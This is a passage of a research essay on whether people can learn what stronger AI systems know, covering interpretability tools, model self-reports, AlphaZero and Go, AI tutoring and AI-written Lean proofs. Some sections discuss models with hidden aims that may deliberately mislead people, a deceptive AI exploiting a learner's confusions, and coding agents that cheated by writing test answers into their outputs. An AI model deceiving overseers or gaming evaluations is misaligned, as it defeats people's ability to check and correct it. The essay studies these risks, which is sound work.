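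A negative result from a tool is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle trained on the activity of a model with a secret word can develop a blind spot for that word. If an oracle finds no sign of a hidden aim, the model may not have one, or the oracle may have learned not to report it.

For now, agents seem to explain models best by experimenting on them from outside. Such experiments can help predict how a model will respond to a changed prompt, but they don't reveal the mechanism behind the response. Researchers may need to understand that mechanism to find hidden aims.

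### Models that report on themselves

A model could also explain itself. Anyone can question it without access to its weights, and the target system might be the only AI capable enough to follow its own reasoning.

Barez and colleagues describe several ways self-reports can go wrong. A model may invent a plausible reason because its training data is full of people giving reasons. It may be overconfident, or give a different account when someone rephrases the question. A model with something to hide may deliberately mislead people. Researchers have trained some models to disclose hidden objectives with high accuracy, so some of these failures may be fixable. But Barez and colleagues recommend using self-reports only as ideas to test by experiment, and say that self-reports can never establish that a model has no hidden aims.

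Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on kinds of prompt they hadn't seen in training. On new investigations, they were about as accurate as Opus 4.8, an outside model that only read the same conversation.

The researchers then tested whether a model has any knowledge of itself that another model can't learn. They trained Qwen3-8B on data about its own behaviour and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, then did the reverse. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, as a model with such knowledge should have. Earlier research had given mixed results, and these are small models, so more capable ones might still have some private knowledge of themselves. If they don't, a separate assistant of similar ability could explain them as well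 as they could explain themselves, and people wouldn't have to rely on a model's account of itself.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Other AIs read the explanations and tried to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak AI readers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Stronger explainers and weaker subjects

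A chain of assistants needs each one to explain a system somewhat stronger than itself. None of these experiments tested that.

| Study | Explainer | System explained | Explainer's relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | GPT-4 | GPT-2 | Much stronger |
| MIT's agents | Models such as GPT-4 | Test functions and image networks | Stronger |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemma-2 models | Stronger |
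| Haklay and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-2, Pythia-160M, LLaMA-7B | Much stronger |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Retrained copies of the model | Three Claude models | About equal |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Stronger |
| Karvonen and colleagues, test of tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-27B | Much stronger |
| Karvonen and colleagues, self-prediction | Two Qwen models | Themselves | Equal |

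Activation oracles are about equal too, since researchers often make them by retraining a copy of the model they want to explain.

Researchers use strong models to explain small ones because small models are cheap to run and open to inspection, and strong agents write better hypotheses. Even the disappointing results therefore come from favourable conditions. If Claude Opus 4.1 can't match human experts on LLaMA-7B, a weaker assistant is unlikely to do better on a stronger model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a frontier model can only be investigated by a model of roughly its own capability, because nothing stronger exists.

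Their method offers some hope for weaker explainers. The result of an experiment on a prompt comes from running the model again, so it is valid however capable the investigator is. Even a fairly simple assistant could have renamed the inputs to randomNum and counted the mistakes. They found that Qwen3.5-397B could carry out successful investigations for less than a tenth of what Opus cost.

A weaker investigator struggles most with deciding what to test. Somebody had to suspect that the names "max" and "min" were to blame before testing them. If the target system's behaviour depended on a concept the investigator lacked, it might run thousands of valid experiments without trying the one that would explain the behaviour.

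### Explanations written for AI readers

If AI agents do most of the explaining, researchers may start designing their tools for agents to read. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for data analysis in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, using small statistical models that predict a number from a table of data, such as a house's price from its features. Each model prints a short description of itself. GPT-4o reads only this description and answers questions about the model, such as what it would predict for a certain input or which input would produce a certain prediction. The model's "agent interpretability score" is the share of questions GPT-4o answers correctly. GPT-4o is far more capable than these models, so this is another case where the explainer is stronger than the system it explains.

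Coding agents then repeatedly rewrote the models to make them more accurate and easier for GPT-4o to read. TabPFN, an existing model, predicted very well but scored 0.17 for readability. One of the rewritten models predicted nearly as well and scored 0.71.

Singh and colleagues gave the best of the evolved models to four AI data analysts and compared their work with analyses by human experts. GPT-4o graded the analysts' work, and its marks rose by 8% for the strongest analyst and 73% for the one that gained most. Directing the analysts to existing tools made for human readers had little effect. On a mortgage dataset, the new tools drew attention to a small effect of gender, and one analyst's average mark rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10.

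Some coding agents cheated by writing answers to the test questions into the text their models printed. The researchers caught this because those models did much worse on the 157 of 200 questions they had held back. HingeEBM involves no cheating, but its printed text is still misleading because it gives a simple equation that only approximates the calculation the model uses to make predictions.

This counts as human understanding only if people can use the text too. Singh and colleagues didn't test any human readers, and they say it is unclear how well their score reflects what people find readable. By Michie's standard, an agent's improved performance isn't evidence of what a person has learned. Such tools could be useful inside a relay of assistants, but a person would still have to be able to use the last explanation.

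The two kinds of readability probably overlap currently. Many of the evolved models print a short equation or a small decision tree, forms that researchers have long recommended for people. GPT-4o is a weak reader by current standards, which may have helped keep the text simple. A more capable model could follow text far too long or dense for a person, and coding agents that optimised for that model would have less reason to keep the text short.

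Even if every explanation is readable, the number of explanations is a problem. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts check a random sample, perhaps 5%, of the explanations that an automated system produces. For a model with a million features, that would be 50,000 explanations, which would take one person about two years of full-time work at five minutes each. That person would learn what many separate features respond to, but very little about how the model uses them together.

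## Experiments on whether people can learn what a stronger machine knows

Someone could read all 50,000 of those explanations without learning to do anything new. Michie's remedy was to test the reader, but researchers have rarely done this with a machine that beats every person at its task. The most direct attempt used AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program that Google DeepMind trained by having it play against itself.

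### Finding something new to teach

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network, which assesses positions, and a search, which explores how the game might continue. When the search prefers one continuation to another, Schut and colleagues assume that some concept accounts for the preference, and that the network represents this concept as a direction in its internal activity. For example, the preferred line might make White's pieces more active. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activity t moves into the rejected one. The researchers look for the vector v that solves

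minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, which removes information unrelated to the concept. (Strictly, the inequality needs a small margin, or a vector of zeros would satisfy it.) The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors would fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers add rejected lines that branch off at later moves.

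They checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The inequality held in 92% of held-out cases for a set of strategic puzzles, and in 76% for concepts from Stockfish, another chess program. When they pushed the network's activity along a concept's vector, the network got better at puzzles on that theme. This suggests that the network uses these concepts, whereas Lomasov and colleagues' probes could show only that the information was there.

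Many of the vectors were useless for teaching, because they represented ideas players already had or applied to a single position. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used only positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether one AI could teach each concept to another. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the teacher's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

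Finally, they checked for novelty. They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In the layer they relied on most, AlphaZero's games produced activity in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of each kind, and calculated

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

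They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 original candidates, 17 or 18 passed both filters.

Here, "novel" only means rare in human games as AlphaZero represents them, because both sets of activity used for the score come from AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster might know such an idea well but seldom get to use it.

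### Four grandmasters

The students were four grandmasters. The published version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), describes them all as current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuation, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

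The study reports percentages, which correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

One concept involved improving a player's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four. In one of the early puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn into attacking it from h6, then retreated to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. The detour mattered because in one critical line White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and this works only if the pawn's advance has already exposed Black's king.

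The experiment failed to teach another concept, which prioritizes space and active pieces over material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round, but rejected its move in a new puzzle in the last round because Black could try to keep extra material. In their notes on the final puzzles, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then played something else.

Learning from AlphaZero therefore mostly meant giving familiar ideas different priorities. Chess players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety, and AlphaZero seems to depart from these rules whenever a position allows it. New priorities are probably much easier to learn than the kind of concept Olah expected to find past human level, which people might be unable to build from ideas they already have.

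The study had no control group, such as grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or who saw its lines from random positions. Schut and colleagues did test random positions on their AI students, which learned something from them, though much less than from the selected ones. The grandmasters may likewise have become better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in general. The last puzzles may also have been easier than the first, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study did not test whether the learning lasted.

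Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary" and a proof of concept, which seems right. It is decent evidence that the most capable people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows. It can't show how much, because the researchers discarded nearly all the candidate ideas before any grandmaster saw them. They also didn't test weaker players, so nobody knows whether only a world champion could have learned these ideas.

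### Ten years of studying Go programs

Professional Go players have been trying to learn from superhuman programs since soon after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Scientific American, they gained access to data on the AI's moves in 2017. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made better decisions and tried new moves more often after superhuman AI arrived.

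Players can improve by copying, though, and Go players have always copied. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening reply that was popular and won a respectable share of games until 1996, when Go Seigen, one of the great players of the century, called it poor. Professionals soon stopped playing it.

Beheim compared 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024 and found that AI had caused only a modest and short-lived disruption in opening moves. A review, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), adds that the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before superhuman AI. But Beheim measured openings by their first two moves, so players could have come to understand the rest of the game differently without any change in this measure.

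Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied those later moves in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They used the engine KataGo to estimate who would end up controlling each point on the board. They then placed extra stones at random and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas shifted together. They represented these links as a matrix and called its largest eigenvalue strategic tension. It is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board at once.

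Tension in professional Go games rose between 1980 and 2026, bringing human play closer to that of the engines. Greater skill alone can't explain this, because among ordinary players tension falls as rank rises. The rise is also hard to attribute to AlphaGo, because it began around 2008, when the best programs used an early form of search and were far from superhuman. Tension peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues also found that in balanced positions people make more and more errors through the late middle game, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have apparently learned to reach the kind of position that engines play well, without learning to play it as well as engines do.

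A 2026 match gives some idea of how far the best player has come. Shin Jinseo, who dominates world Go, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He lost the first and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. Professionals lose about 90% of casual games against a similar program, FineArt, with the same handicap. Nate Morse, a Go teacher, pointed out in an interview with Lantz in *go lives* that some of KataGo's features for handicap games had been toned down.

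In the second game, KataGo went into a notoriously complicated corner sequence. Shin Jinseo played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers. Morse thought Shin calculated variations at least as well as the program throughout the match. KataGo's great advantage was judging which of the resulting positions was better, and Morse described that judgement as a black box. If he is right, professionals have learned many of the machine's moves in ten years of study, but not the judgement that produces them.

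Knowing Go is different from knowing how a Go program chooses its moves. In the first game, KataGo opened with a strange move, and Shin Jinseo concluded that it was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He played too defensively, then overcompensated and lost, apparently because he was wrong about how the program was choosing its moves.

Morse also said that one reason players took to KataGo as a teacher was that it estimates the score in points, which is how people assess a game. Earlier programs gave only a chance of winning, so players could immediately learn more from KataGo.

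### Whether a machine's idea survives without the machine

What people learn from a machine may die out once they stop consulting it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 people playing a simple game. Each player made ten moves through a network whose links added or subtracted points. Someone who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points each to reach links worth 400, which could earn 2,650 points (7 × 400 − 3 × 50). But people dislike losses and tended to avoid the links that lost points.

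The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines that had practised on 1,000 networks. From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, repeated them, and later solved new networks on their own. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

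Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person in the next generation learned it from the machines. Nine of these populations still had it at the end, three generations after people last watched a machine play. The mixed populations' lead in average score shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last.

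The players did more than imitate, since every network was new to them and memorised moves would have been useless. In each generation of learners, about 30% to 50% of players in the mixed populations also wrote that they accepted losses on purpose.

Getting this result took some tuning. In pilot experiments, people found the simple strategies without a machine and couldn't learn the ones that required long, exact sequences. In simulations, good strategies failed to spread if they were hard to pass on or if it was hard to tell who was doing well. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a program whose success has not yet given people new intuitions.

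The winning strategy in this game can be stated in one sentence, and learners could identify it from the scores. About 87% of them chose the highest scorer available. An explanation of the target system's aims would have no such score, so people would have to choose between rival explanations on some other basis, and they might easily prefer the clearest or most reassuring one.

### Explanations that please AI judges

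AlphaZero and the machines in this game taught people only by example. Language models can also give explanations, and the 2025 trial *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tested whether these help people learn to find a fault quickly by choosing the most informative test. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from the other four always yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven yields 0.54 bits on average. A program learned this strategy from electrical circuits, and language models put its rules into plain English.

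Participants practised on circuits, then chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 received only feedback on their answers, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead.

The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem.

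The experts' explanations may have helped the 56 people who did best on their first problem. Among them, those who read the explanations did better on circuits than those who taught themselves, by about one standard deviation. But the researchers found this while exploring the data, and the groups averaged fewer than 20 people. The language models' explanations gave even these people no advantage.

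If good explanations help the most able people most, even with much harder material, then enhanced people would learn more from an AI teacher than anyone else would, and enhancement and AI teaching would reinforce each other. The grandmasters don't fit that pattern, since the one who solved the most puzzles at the start improved the least, but four people are too few to be strong evidence.

AI judges had rated explanations like the language models' above the handwritten templates from earlier studies. The judges seem to have favored context and detail, while the experts' explanations were brief and stuck to the main rule. For one task, several highly rated explanations also contained a critical error, which human experts had to catch. The language models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well explain better, but having another model judge them would be a bad way to find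 out.

That casts some doubt on a more encouraging result. Experts often can't explain how they work, and Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a model could do it for them. They gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a child makes a mistake in maths, each with one reply by a novice tutor and one by an expert. GPT-4o wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers then recruited five groups of 100 people who had never tutored maths. Four groups each read different guidance, the fifth read none, and everyone replied to five mistakes. The researchers excluded people who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, which left 456 for the analysis. GPT-4o marked each reply out of ten for usefulness and for caring.

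| Guidance | People | Average shortfall from experts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without the conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations, in exactly three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Experts' own account, from interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations, in any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

The last group did about as well as the experts, and 0.52 points better than people who read the experts' own account. Nearly all the clear improvement was in caring, where the difference was 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The novices may have learned little beyond being kinder, since GPT-4o's guidance was to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the experts' account listed encouragement as one option among many.

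GPT-4o also graded replies that followed its own advice. As a partial check, Cho and colleagues compared its grades with those of human tutors on a sample of replies. But the conversations came from an archive, so no child read or learned from the novices' replies. The fault-finding trial used a more objective measure, whether a person picked an informative test, and the explanations did not help people do that.

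Even so, the method might help people understand machines. An intermediate AI could compare thousands of decisions by a stronger system with those of a weaker one, then describe what the stronger one does differently. Grandmasters could test whether such a description of AlphaZero's play helps them with new positions.

### A tutor that keeps track of its student

All these teachers gave the same lesson to everyone in a group. A good human tutor notices what a student has misunderstood and changes the lesson. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should do this when they explain themselves.

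In agentic interpretability, a model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it over a long conversation. It learns what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to adapt its explanations. The idea draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance.

Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then introduce a new concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37", set puzzles on it at the player's level and answer the player's questions. Researchers have already tried adding words to a model's vocabulary to name concepts that differ slightly from human ones, such as the model's own notion of a good answer.

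This would make step-by-step explanations more like private tuition, but it is only a proposal, and its examples are hypothetical. It would also be hard to evaluate. Each lesson depends on the student's replies, so researchers can't easily rerun one with a single change. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could partly stand in for students. The fault-finding trial is a reason to be wary of that, because its AI judges preferred explanations that taught people nothing.

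Their main warning is that the method relies on a cooperative model, so it may be the wrong tool for one that is successfully deceiving people. A conversation can also leave out important behaviour without anyone noticing. For high-stakes uses, such as checking for hidden goals, they think inspecting a model's internals may work better. They want people to use agentic interpretability now, to catch up while most advanced models are still largely cooperative.

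The danger seems greater than a few omissions. A detailed picture of what a person knows and what confuses them is what a deceptive AI would need to mislead them. Two models with opposite intentions could ask a student the same questions, so the approach is far better suited to learning what a system knows about chess or proteins than to learning what it is trying to do.

Kim and colleagues suggest one way of using it on a model that might be lying. Researchers could question the model while altering its internal activity, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery, and look for contradictions between its answers and what they observe. A lying model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it doesn't control. The method's success would depend on how well researchers could read that evidence, which they can't yet do reliably.

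### What everyday help does to understanding

People's ability to learn from a stronger AI may also depend on how years of ordinary AI help have affected them. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes a contest between people who wrote captions alone and people who used a language model. Those who used the model produced more ideas with less effort. The funniest captions came mostly from people, although teams of people and AI took the top places. People in those teams felt less ownership of the result. The contest did not measure learning, but the drop in effort is a worrying sign because people usually have to work at something to understand it.

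Cerioli and colleagues warn that, without careful teaching, learners may passively copy an AI's output and leave the critical reasoning to it. Go professionals have a strong reason to learn more than that, because they play tournaments without the machine. Someone who can consult an AI all day at work has much less reason to learn what it knows, and might get better results while understanding less. People in the network game also had to play without the AI, so both it and Go may overstate how much people learn from an AI they can always consult.

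## Machine proofs in mathematics as a live case

Mathematicians can now consult an AI all day, and in 2026 AI systems began producing results faster than mathematicians could read them. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026), an average result took about three hours of computation, and fewer than half came with a computer-checked proof. In November a mathematician working with Claude settled the most famous open problem in mathematics, and at first nobody could read the proof.

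Readers of machine proofs are experts who badly want to understand them, and they know that much of what they are reading is correct. People might be in a similar position with the target system if it behaved well. But nobody planned this case as a study of human understanding, so it has no control group and no test of what readers learned.

### What Lean checks

A formal proof spells out every definition and every inference in a language that a computer can check. Lean is the most popular program for writing such proofs. A person or an AI writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. According to *OPAL* (2026), the code in and around Mathlib now exceeds 2.4 million lines.

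A proof can pass this check and teach its readers nothing, and people were writing proofs like that long before AI. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that a certain large number isn't prime by writing out its factors:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Anyone can multiply Cole's factors and be certain they are correct, but the proof doesn't show how he found them or how to find the factors of the next number.

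Whether people can read a proof also depends on which concepts they already have names for. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests judging a proof by its size relative to a shared library. Suppose a library has 20 definitions, each using the previous one twice. Someone who knows the names reads 20 short lines. Written out in basic symbols, the last definition is about a million symbols long (2²⁰). Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, found this pattern in Mathlib, where definitions stay about equally short however many layers lie beneath them, while their fully expanded length grows exponentially with the number of layers.

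### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly ½. These zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The problem had been open since 1859.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, with no paper to explain them. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would be about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge said he couldn't have produced anything readable, and he thought most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary.

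Checking it took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, which two independent tools confirmed.
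4. The proof is valid according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages.

The last check matters more than it used to. AI models have become very good at finding bugs, and in 2026 they exposed several in Lean's kernel and its rivals. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how this led him to write a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The checker was ready just in time for the Riemann proof.

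*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of the independent checkers checked the entire proof in under half an hour. At five minutes a page, which is fast for research mathematics, a person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to read 60,000 pages.

### Whether anyone can read it yet

The outline became clear quickly. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together*, an illustrated guide, breaks the argument into 14 components with one hard estimate at the start. The estimate concerns sums over the primes such as

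G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y, summing over n ≤ y

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The proof shows that certain combinations of such sums never rise much above √y over some very long stretches of numbers. A zero with a real part greater than ½ would force them higher, so there are no such zeros. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is ½, so there are none on the other side either.

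A good mathematics student could follow that much. The estimate is harder, because it uses chains of about √x "theta lifts" (a way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another) and a large part of modern number theory.

Shortening the code went well at first. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite in two editions. The line counts below come from *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026), except the one for the compact edition, which comes from *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

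| Version | Lines, including comments |
|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 17.5 million |
| The original after a week of community trimming | 13.7 million |
| Sernau's readable edition | 478,000 |
| Sernau's compact edition | 113,000 |

The readable edition has documentation for people throughout, whereas only one file in the original contained comments. Progress then stalled, and the readable edition stayed at about 480,000 lines over the next two days even though contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and needs a new mathematical idea.

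Jay reports that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the original proof, and that the rest builds tools that argument needs, many of which Mathlib lacked. By Letovsky's measure, the proof will get shorter as the library grows, even if nobody edits it.

Two mathematicians have tried to write the proof out for people. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted 164 pages the day after the release and 265 the day after that, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which Rubinstein calls a working draft, deduces the hypothesis from the hard estimate and reduces the estimate to thirteen further claims, none of which it fully proves. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, building on the Lean proof, Sernau's rewrite and Rubinstein's guide. It too leaves out the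 central arithmetic bound.

Both accounts cover the easier part but not the hard one. No complete readable proof seems to have appeared by 5 December, fifteen days after the release. That is very little time for a proof of this size, though interest is high. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear a talk about it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

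### Results that were easier to absorb

People have understood other results from the same year much faster. In July 2026 a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared, and Terence Tao worked to understand it.

The conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space at each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map undoes it, sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original. Any counterexample must send two different points to the same place. Given the polynomials and the two points, a student with algebra software can verify a counterexample by calculating the determinant and plugging in the points.

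That student still wouldn't know why such a map exists or how anyone could have found it, much as with Cole's factors. But the map is small enough that a mathematician can experiment on it by changing a term and seeing what no longer holds.

The second case is the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that gives an operator with no such subspace. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that a formal version passed computer checkers.

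This is harder to check by hand than a list of polynomials because the reader needs an argument that no subspace works. But it is only five pages long, and specialists have known similar operators on more general spaces since Per Enflo's work in the 1970s. After three days, it is too soon to know how much they have learned from it.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes what may be the fastest case on record, in which five mathematicians understood an AI result, checked it and related it to the existing literature within a day.

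Proofs seem easiest to absorb when they are short, concern a definite object, and stay close to what specialists already know. The Riemann proof meets the last condition to some extent, since most of its tools came from human mathematicians, but it needs so many of them that few people know them all. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. He put a readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow first, a readable but incomplete one about the Navier–Stokes equations second, and the Riemann proof last.

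A problem's difficulty is a poor guide to how hard its solution will be to understand. The invariant subspace problem was open for decades, but its answer fits in five pages.

### Compression debt

The Riemann proof is an extreme case, but AI-written proofs tend to be long. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), a summary on an AI-written news site, describes a study that measured this using the 156,127 theorems in Mathlib. The study defines a theorem's compression debt as how much of its proof the author wrote out in full instead of splitting into named lemmas that later work can use. It compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with Mathlib.

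For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were roughly twenty times longer and had far more compression debt. Both people and AI agents are less likely to build on a theorem with a lot of compression debt.

Another measurement supports the same conclusion. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures the share of removable repetition that authors removed from their proofs. The share was 73% in Mathlib and 61% in human research code, and it was lower in OpenAI's proofs than in Mathlib.

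Ordinary maintenance won't close a gap this large. Mathlib's contributors put a lot of work into maintenance, yet it shortens human proofs by only a few percent over several years. *OPAL* examined more than 30,000 changes to the library and found that 41.4% of those made since it settled into its current version improved existing proofs and added no new mathematics. If maintenance took 5% off a proof every three years, a proof twenty times too long would take about 175 years to reach normal length.

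But human maintenance starts with proofs that people have already tidied, and rewriting an untidied proof can make it much shorter. Sernau's readable edition of the Riemann proof came out five days after the original and is about 37 times shorter. AI wrote the original and did much of the work of shortening it.

The study found that, allowing for length, agents chose to build on theorems with about as much compression debt as the ones people chose. This is encouraging because if developers rewarded agents for proofs that other agents reuse, those proofs might also suit human readers, at least while agents and people make similar choices.

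### The dispute over proof and insight

De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can understand and share, and that it should give them insight. They point out that mathematicians value proof partly because it doesn't depend on anyone's word, since a reader can in principle check every step alone. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because several programs accepted 17 million lines of code is relying on testimony, even if it is good testimony.

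This is a fair description of what most mathematicians now know about the Riemann hypothesis, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny that the hypothesis has been proved. Readable proofs can be wrong. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

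DeMillo and Lipton's complaint in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) is more practical. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. That process depends on scarce human attention, and they call OpenAI's October release an "industrial pollution" of mathematics. Their complaint has some support. Five people working for a day, in what was a quick case, put in up to 40 hours of expert time, whereas OpenAI's model needed about three hours for an average result.

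Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, accepts the shortage but draws a different conclusion in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He says that just knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable, but that the work isn't finished until he understands why, and somebody needs the time and recognition to finish it. He has doubts about leaving that to current models because he finds that they write mathematics poorly, spending paragraphs on elementary details and hiding the key point in a turn of phrase.

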